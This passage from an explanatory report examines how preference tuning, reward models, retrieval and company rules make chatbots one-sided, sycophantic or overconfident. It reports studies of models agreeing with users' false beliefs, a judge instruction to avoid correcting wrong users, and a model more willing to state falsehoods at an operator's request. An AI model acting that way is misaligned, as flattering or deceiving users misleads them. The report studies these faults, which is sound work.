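| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this formula and puts the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. Developers can't simply raise β to 1, because a high penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, whose answers people like less (*Diverse Preference Optimization*, 2025).

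Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) coined the term "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* for the extreme case in which tuning virtually disregards minority preferences. They stress that the result depends on the starting model as well as the raters. If that model gives answer B nine times out of ten, tuning with β = 1 produces answer A only 21% of the time, even though 70% of raters prefer A. A perfect reward model would not help, because the penalty pulls the result towards the starting model.

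Xiao and colleagues' experiments on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, support the point about starting models but provide little evidence about opinions. For each prompt, they drew two responses and compared how likely the starting model was to write each one. The starting model usually gave nearly all the probability to one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that length partly explains this, since a long response has a lower probability than a short one whatever view it expresses.

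### What happened in trained models

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this more directly. They trained reward models on everyday value questions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, with labels that favoured one side unanimously, by 75 to 25, or by 55 to 45. They then tuned Llama-3.1 against each reward model and counted how often the tuned model chose the favoured side on new questions.

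With a very weak penalty (β = 0.001), the model chose the favoured side on 92% of questions after unanimous labels, 93% after the 75/25 split and 70% after the 55/45 split. Reversing a quarter of the labels therefore made no visible difference. With a stronger penalty (β = 0.2), the figures were 52%, 58% and 47%, close to where the model started.

The simple arithmetic overestimates the shift towards the favoured side. At β = 0.1, even unanimous labels brought that side only to 57%, because the reward models learned much smaller score gaps than the labels implied. A 75/25 split corresponds to a gap of about 1.10, but the median gaps in the trained reward models were between 0.03 and 0.26. A developer with far more comparisons might get larger gaps and a sharper collapse.

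The reward models also favoured one side more often than the labels did. Each training question had a single label, and the researchers created the 75/25 split by reversing the label on a random quarter of the questions. The reward models could not predict which labels were reversed, so they learned that one side usually wins and favoured it on 83% to 100% of questions. Real raters don't disagree at random. If people prefer flexible plans for holidays and detailed ones for surgery, a good reward model could learn the difference.

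The training used only multiple-choice questions, but it also shifted the models' written answers. A language model rated the stance of these answers from 1 to 7, with 7 for full support of the favoured side. After tuning on unanimous labels, the average was 4.4 at β = 0.2, 5.5 at β = 0.02 and 6.2 at β = 0.001. The starting average was 4.0 only because the researchers averaged runs trained in opposite directions, so the original answers may not have been balanced. About a third of the written answers from the models with the weakest penalty (β = 0.001) were malformed.

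Dierking and colleagues found that fine-tuning can leave a model giving one side even when a reader asks for the other. They tuned GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and told it which side to argue from. At β = 2 it could still follow instructions towards either side on more than 80% of questions, but at β = 0.05 this fell to fewer than 25%. The loss was smaller when models wrote freely. One Llama model picked the trained option under almost any instruction, but could still, on average, argue the opposite case in its own words. That model had learned from example answers rather than preferences, so other kinds of fine-tuning can also narrow a model in this way.

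### Whole answers and noisy raters

Preference collapse makes answers uniform, but it can remove one-sided answers as well as minority ones, because raters compare whole answers and one answer can contain both views. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that sets out A and B to an answer that gives only A. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the two-sided answer by about 58, so a model that initially gave each answer half the time would give the two-sided one 98% of the time.

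Even if tuning preserved the raters' split, answers could still be one-sided. If 70% of raters prefer view A and 30% prefer view B, a model that gives A to 70% of users and B to the other 30% matches that split, but each user sees only one view. This matters more for a question of fact, such as what killed the dinosaurs, than for a request for a story, where users don't need to see the alternatives.

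Some disagreement among raters is noise. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences published by Anthropic, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If raters choose the better-written answer 70% of the time and pick the other by mistake 30% of the time, a model should learn to always write the better one. A developer can't tell from the labels alone whether a minority made mistakes or held another view.

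The arithmetic shows how preference tuning can turn a small preference into a fixed habit, and Dierking and colleagues' experiment shows this happening on value questions with two ready-made options. Whether models learn to give one-sided answers depends on what raters reward in complete answers to contested questions.

### Agreement with the person asking

Raters may reward agreement with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful, assertive or in line with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how each feature affected which answer raters preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points,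 and truthfulness also helped.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. In each prompt, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and the preference model scored truthful answers and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. It scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing answer over such a correction 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also chose truthful answers less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

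Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but others fell when Sharma and colleagues used the preference model to pick the best of several answers. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why the effect can go either way. Let *p* be the probability that the starting model agrees with a user's false belief, and let *m* be the average of e^{r/β} over its agreeing or its correcting answers. Their analysis implies that ideal tuning gives

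$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{tuned}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{tuned}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_{\mathrm{agree}}}{m_{\mathrm{correct}}}$$

Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.3 points higher than every correction, and β is 0.1. The tuned model then agrees 83% of the time. If corrections score 0.3 points higher instead, it agrees about 1% of the time.

Because the average is exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. For example, 99% of agreeing answers might score half a point below the corrections, while 1% are charming enough to score a point above. With β = 0.1, *m* is then about 220 times as large for agreement as for correction, and the tuned model agrees 98% of the time. A developer who checked only average scores would have expected tuning to favour correction.

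Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using many prompts that contained a mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. Overall, a model tuned by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version trained only on example dialogues.

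These experiments use false beliefs, where agreement is plainly an error. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), provides the best evidence on how raters treat contested questions. They graded how far answers in three sets of human preferences agreed with claims in the user's message. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

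| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. Raters' preference for agreement is modest, often strongest where agreement is appropriate, and nearly absent from Community Alignment, a dataset that sampled raters across five countries to study diverse values. Raters in all three datasets liked agreement less on contested factual claims than on valid ones.

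Even a modest preference can matter after tuning. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. If two answers differed only in agreeableness, ideal tuning with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable one by about 35. Real answers differ in many ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these comparisons, so the factor of 35 is an upper-end illustration rather than a forecast.

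OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite an account in which the company blames too much weight on short-term preference signals. Users may not notice milder cases. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes studies in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and sycophantic models as less biased.

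Language models that act as judges can introduce the same preference without any human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness. For "social harmony", Claude wrote that the judge should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 such values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Training a small Llama model to satisfy the instructions for these values produced inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite of each value. For 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

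### Opposite framings of one question

A chatbot that agrees with a statement may hold a stable position or may agree with anything. Researchers can tell the difference by also presenting the opposite statement. Buchan (2026) did this in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, testing Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 25 topics. The model agreed that books were better than films 90% of the time and rejected the reverse claim about as often, which suggests a stable position rather than sycophancy. On seven topics, it agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Most of these were matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee.

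The model accepted fewer than 6% of false statements about well-established facts, such as the claim that the Earth is flat. Contested questions probably fall somewhere in between. In another set of topics, the model agreed with a statement about the ethics of zoos 73% of the time and with the opposite statement 87% of the time.

Buchan's main prompt makes such contradictions more likely. Its instructions were to answer as a friend in casual conversation, to give an opinion and not "a balanced analysis", and to begin with yes or no. Few chatbot users ask for that. But newer models still tend to agree with users in ordinary conversation. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o agreed with participants' stated positions more than they challenged them, on average across 30 tasks. Small changes in phrasing also matter. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites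 an earlier experiment in which models gave way more often to beliefs stated in the first person than in the third, whatever expertise the user claimed.

Venkit and colleagues called GPT-5's opposite answers about bottled water sycophantic, but the model may simply have been doing what it was asked. Framing experiments also suggest a way to distinguish these explanations, which is to keep the question neutral and change only the user's opinion, as in "I think we should ban bottled water. What are the arguments?" If the model still changes its case, sycophancy is the better explanation.

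### A political lean in reward models

A chatbot with a political lean, unlike one that only agreed with its users, would tend to favour the same side whoever asked. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, looked for such a lean in reward models. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, in similar style and length. All three public reward models they tested, which had learned from ordinary human preferences, gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

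Researchers also trained reward models of three sizes on facts instead of human preferences, using four sets of true and false statements about science, everyday life and Wikipedia entries. Surprisingly, the resulting model scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further left.

Fulay and colleagues tested whether political content in the datasets explained the lean. It made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. They also tested whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared some habit of style, such as more negations, by training a simple program that uses only short runs of words. The program reproduced the pattern on one dataset, which GPT-4 and Gemini had written, but not on the other three. The cause of the lean is therefore unknown, though base models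 may already have learned from their training text which political views tend to appear alongside scientific facts.

The lean was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxation both kinds of reward model preferred right-leaning statements. Part of the lean on climate may reflect accuracy rather than bias, because a statement that accepts the evidence for warming is more accurate than one that rejects it. This explanation is weaker for labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about values.

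*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews later studies and reports that they mostly found a left lean in finished chatbots, although one re-examination found a smaller effect and another study found both left-leaning and right-leaning positions, depending on the topic. These findings agree with Fulay and colleagues' result but don't replicate it, since a finished chatbot's lean could come from any stage of training. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues in which base models leaned somewhat to the right and fine-tuned ones to the left, which suggests that fine-tuning plays a part.

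The review also argues that the lean is inevitable in aligned models. An experiment by Dierking and colleagues makes the strong form of this claim hard to accept. They took survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers. Their starting model chose the liberal answer 82% of the time. They then trained one copy on each group's answers, and on average the copies chose their own group's answer on 93% of new questions. Since neither copy could exceed 100%, the conservative one must have reached at least 86%. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can move a model's lean a long way in either direction, though a defender of the review's claim could reply that this training didn't aim at honesty or harmlessness.

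None of this shows that political lean causes one-sided answers. Fulay and colleagues scored single statements, not answers to questions. A reward model that scores a left-leaning statement above a right-leaning one might still give its highest score to an answer that presents both views fairly.

### Other causes of the same fault

Training text is the most serious alternative explanation for one-sided answers. If it presents one theory of a disputed event a hundred times as often as another, the model may hardly ever write the second even before fine-tuning, and raters may never see it. Example dialogues can add to this imbalance before preference tuning begins, particularly if they were written by another language model that tended to defend one side.

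When a chatbot searches the web, the pages it retrieves can also make its answers one-sided. For *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, Li and Sinnamon (2024) put 48 real search queries to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity every day for a week in June 2023, including "why alternative energy is bad" and "renewable energy is important". The answers tended to match the tone of the query, and the two services that cited sources relied heavily on news, business and digital media sites. A search for why something is bad finds pages that say it is bad, and a faithful summary of those pages will be one-sided even if the raters had no preference. These were early products, but the mechanism would work the same way today.

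Operators can cause or prevent the fault through hidden instructions, and information about the user can also affect it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Each model's parameters stayed the same, so the extra agreement came from the profile, although training presumably determined how strongly each model responded to it.

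A question's wording probably matters most in audits that ask slanted questions, as DeepTRACE did. A model trained only on example dialogues, with no preference tuning, would also learn to give reasons for a ban when someone asks for them.

### What a controlled comparison would need

To separate these causes, researchers would have to start from one base model and change one thing at a time. This is already partly possible because Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 are available in versions saved after each stage of training. Researchers could put the same contested questions to every version, with search and system prompts switched off, and see at which stage the second position disappears. They would need to test the tuned versions with and without the chat format, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did. Base models also need a few example answers in the prompt before they respond usefully, and these should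 include one-sided and two-sided examples so that they don't decide the result.

That comparison would show when one-sidedness appears but not which feature of the preferences caused it. To identify the feature, researchers would have to train several copies of the model on different preferences while keeping the prompts, the candidate answers and β the same. One copy could learn from raters who split evenly between two positions and another from raters who split 70 to 30. The candidates would have to include two-sided answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do, and researchers could test that with another pair of copies.

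Each test question should come in a neutral wording and in wordings slanted toward each side, with and without a stated opinion from the user. If one-sided answers come from the majority's taste or a political lean, the same position should dominate in every version. If they come from a tendency to agree with the user, the position should change with the user's opinion even when the request is neutral. If the answer changes only when the user asks for one side's reasons, the model is probably following instructions.

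The graders should record which side each answer takes, which positions it includes, and how it describes the evidence for them. They should also compare answers of similar length. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in one-sided answers from 50% to 60%, the researchers would need about 390 independent answers from each model. They would also need to repeat each training run several times. Dierking and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance.

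## Training and rules for admitting uncertainty and disagreement

Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing never scores worse than answering "I don't know". The simplest way to change this is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If a model's best answer has a probability *q* of being right, giving it earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* points on average. That is more than zero only if

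$$q>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by guessing, so it should abstain, while one that is 80% sure would average 0.2 points and should answer. C. K. Chow worked out this rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an unclear input. An examiner can create the same incentive without deductions by giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer.

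The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm it would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less damage than inventing a weight limit for a lift. A model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it if a mistake loses one point, but abstain if a mistake loses three. They therefore propose stating the penalty in each test question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses to the stakes.

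### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues tested this proposal on four models with the SimpleQA questions. They wanted to see which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt their safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | One-point penalty, not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | One-point penalty, stated |
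|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered GPT-5's plain accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but it raised the model's score from 0.18 to 0.30 when the question stated a one-point penalty. Accuracy also improved slightly when the question said that only right answers would earn credit. Abstaining was pointless under that rule, so the researchers had the models pick the better of their two answers instead.

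The check would also have improved scores if points had been deducted without telling the models. Under that rule, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 even without the check.

The table also shows that the check reduced right answers. When the question didn't mention grading, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14% and reduced its right answers by 7 percentage points. The check was therefore worth using if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. For Gemini 3 Pro, which lost more right answers for each error it avoided, the threshold is about half.

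At stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty. Someone who asks a chatbot for the dose of a medicine doesn't add that a mistake carries a nine-point penalty, so the chatbot has to judge the stakes from the question, and a test with stated penalties doesn't measure that skill. OpenAI's written rules don't specify a penalty either. They rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which fits any penalty above zero and so any confidence threshold for answering.

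Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, proposes that leaderboards count right, wrong and declined answers separately and report calibration beside accuracy. Ravikumar accepts that this would mainly influence which models developers release, and would affect training only where a benchmark is also used as training data. Reporting these figures doesn't guarantee a more cautious model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 with a slightly lower net score than Mythos 5, though the difference was within the margin of error.

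### Rewarding abstention during training

Developers can build a penalty for wrong answers into reinforcement learning to change what a chatbot does when the prompt doesn't mention one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, with four-option questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1. The researchers varied the reward *r* for "I don't know". Answering earns more on average than "I don't know" when the probability of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2.

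| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

Neither model declined any question at a reward of −0.5. This makes sense because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never scores better than guessing.

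Before training, when Qwen had to choose one of the four options, it got 67.5% of the questions right and 32.5% wrong. When the untrained model could also answer "I don't know", it got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. Training with a reward of 0.3 cut its wrong answers to 10.3%, but also cut its right answers to 48.0%. Compared with the untrained model that could say "I don't know", the trained model gave 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 17 fewer right ones, which is a good trade only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. The test had only about 100 questions, so each of these figures could easily be off by several points.

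On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite hardly ever abstained before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model never abstained. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". The random examples couldn't teach the model which problems it couldn't solve, but they made it abstain often enough for reinforcement learning to reward abstention. After reinforcement learning, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and right answers from 46% to 35%.

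Some questions have no answer, such as a mathematics problem that asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise such questions. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1.

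The trained model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and gave a correct explanation for 55.1% of them. On answerable questions, its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, while needless "I don't know" replies rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. A version without the penalty for needless abstention declined 36.2% of answerable questions.

Comparing Abstain-R1 only with the model it was trained from doesn't show the full loss of accuracy from training on unanswerable questions. When Liang and colleagues left those questions out of the training, the model got 67.5% of answerable questions right, ten percentage points more than Abstain-R1, but declined only 4.4% of unanswerable ones. A developer who wants the better refusals may have to give up about ten right answers per 100 answerable questions. Prompting is an alternative that requires no training. With five worked examples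 in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the untrained model declined 59.2% of unanswerable questions.

This training also favours fabrication when a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, such as the year an obscure railway opened, because a wrong guess earns a higher reward than "I don't know". Even so, wrong answers to answerable questions fell from about 32% to 22% in the test.

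### How a penalty can silence a model

Granite declined every medical question at the highest reward, although it had answered 47% of them correctly before training. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain how such a collapse can happen. They treat the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. The model answers with probability *p* = σ(*v*), where σ is the same S-shaped function that appears in the Bradley–Terry model and training adjusts the number *v*. The effect of a small change in *v* is

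$$\frac{dp}{dv}=p(1-p)$$

The probability that the model answers, multiplied by the probability that it doesn't, is 0.25 when it answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model both change the model's behaviour in proportion to this product. Once a model has almost stopped answering, both effects are close to zero, so the penalty is too weak to restore the old behaviour.

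Collapse also requires that answering every question scores worse on average than abstaining, and that the same parameters control abstention on all questions. Learning to abstain on hard questions then makes the model more likely to abstain on easy ones. Jha and colleagues' results fit this theory, though two models are too few to confirm it. Abstaining earned 0.3 points. Granite, which would have averaged about −0.06 points by answering every question, collapsed, while Qwen, which would have averaged 0.35, kept answering most questions.

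Che and colleagues deliberately caused a collapse in answering by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, with a penalty for wrong answers. On 500 new questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, 94–97% of the answers were still right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps before it partly recovered.

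A developer could easily mistake this problem for progress, because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero during training as the model stops answering.

A common training method can also cancel a developer's chosen penalty for wrong answers. It compares the score of each attempt at a question with the scores of the model's other attempts, then divides the difference by the spread of the scores. If one attempt out of 16 gives an answer and the other 15 abstain, the answer's adjusted score is +√15 if it is right and −√15 if it is wrong, whether the developer set the penalty at one point or nine. In this case, the penalty is effectively one point. A developer who sets the penalty at 4.5 points, so that the model answers only when it is at least 82% sure, may end up training it to answer when it is 60% sure.

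Che and colleagues remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and software later withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. Each answer earns 1 minus its Brier score (the squared gap between confidence and outcome), plus a bonus if it is correct. Without the bonus, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence would average 0.76, while one that always answers wrongly and reports 0% would earn 1. With the researchers' 2-point bonus, the first model averages 1.56 and the second still earns 1.

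With this method, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of answers that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The method trains the model's confidence directly, whereas Bounded DPO only limits how certain preference tuning can make a model. But the researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity and did not test whether a model could learn to put it into words, which users need. They also chose training questions on which a model that always answered would lose points. Other projects have used one-point penalties to reduce fabrication without a collapse.

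### Why disputed questions need a different remedy

All these methods rely on an answer key, which a contested question doesn't have. "I don't know" is also a poor reply to such a question. A chatbot that doesn't know when a railway opened can say little more than that, but one that is asked what killed the dinosaurs can describe both explanations and the evidence for each.

Ravikumar's scoring proposal covers only cases where a model declines to answer because its confidence is too low. It does not specify how to score a partial answer, which gives the available information without committing to a conclusion. Good answers to contested questions are often partial, so developers have handled these questions mainly through written rules.

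OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. The February 2025 version includes rules titled "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", according to thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It also prohibits steering users by emphasising some perspectives and leaving out others, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. If a user asks about climate policy, for example, ChatGPT should give both economic and environmental arguments.

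Under OpenAI's rules, objectivity is a default that the user can change. The one-sided replies to slanted questions that DeepTRACE counted as failures may therefore comply with those rules.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. Under the constitution, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty and sound neither more nor less confident than it is. It should give balanced information on contested political questions but avoid false balance by saying plainly what the evidence shows where the evidence is clear. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the text directly in training to create examples and rank responses.

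Anthropic also rewards Claude for certain character traits during reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several. One is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as "being a conservative nor liberal". This aim is reasonable for questions of value but risky for questions of fact. When the evidence supports a claim that one party makes and the other denies, an accurate answer will sound partisan to some readers, and a model could avoid this only by understating the evidence.

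Written rules don't apply to every product built on a model. Businesses that use Claude through its programming interface can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. The system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is more willing than other recent Claude models to say something false when an operator tells it to, if the falsehood seems unlikely to do much harm.

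### How the companies measure even-handedness

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. The grader checks whether each answer dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, presents political opinions as the model's own, covers one side more fully, or refuses without good reason.

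The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions pulled the models further from neutrality than charged conservative ones. Sycophancy alone wouldn't explain that difference. It could reflect a political lean in the models or more provocative wording in the liberal questions.

OpenAI also graded a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. The estimate covers replies on every subject, including recipes and computer code. If 1% of replies concerned politics, up to about 1% of those could be biased and the overall rate would still be within the estimate.

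The test leaves out web search and doesn't penalize a one-sided answer when the user asked for one side. These choices help explain how GPT-5 could do well on it yet give one-sided answers to most of DeepTRACE's debate questions when it used web search.

Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Each pair has requests from opposite sides, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model answered both requests with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the model refused.

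| Model | Even-handedness | Answers acknowledging opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. The comparison isn't quite equal because the Claude models had instructions to be even-handed in their system prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

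Each company used its own model as the main grader. Anthropic also checked its grader against others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the even-handedness grades in a sample, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. High agreement makes the results repeatable, but the grades could still be wrong. If chatbots from different companies share a political lean, as several studies suggest, they may all grade a slanted phrase as neutral.

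Anthropic has continued to test new models for political even-handedness, including Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. In a separate test, described in an update on election safeguards, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than 600 prompts about the 2026 US midterm elections. The models searched the web in response to 92% and 95% of the prompts, respectively. Searching should reduce out-of-date answers about candidates and deadlines, but it doesn't show that the answers were balanced.

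The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models answer more neutrally, and more users trusted the results. Hall suggests companies could measure these perceptions and adjust their models accordingly.

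Users' perceptions are useful because they don't depend on a company's own grader. But they are a risky target for training, since in other studies people rated sycophantic models as less biased. A company that trained its model to seem neutral to each user might end up with one that agreed with each of them.

### The US order on federal purchases

Political pressure gives companies another reason to publish such tests. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against what it calls "woke AI". President Trump had signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological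 neutrality", developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order covers what the government buys, not the chatbots that companies offer to the public, so developers face its requirements through contract terms. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing policy, issued guidance for carrying out the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Vendors can show that they comply by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations, so a company's own even-handedness test may help it win government business.

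The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty fits good practice on contested questions. The neutrality principle is harder to apply because an agency must decide which judgments are ideological. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which is associated mainly with the political left. A vendor could reasonably conclude that a left-leaning answer puts a contract at greater risk than a right-leaning one, and adjust its model to suit the buyer rather than follow the evidence.

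### Real balance and its appearance

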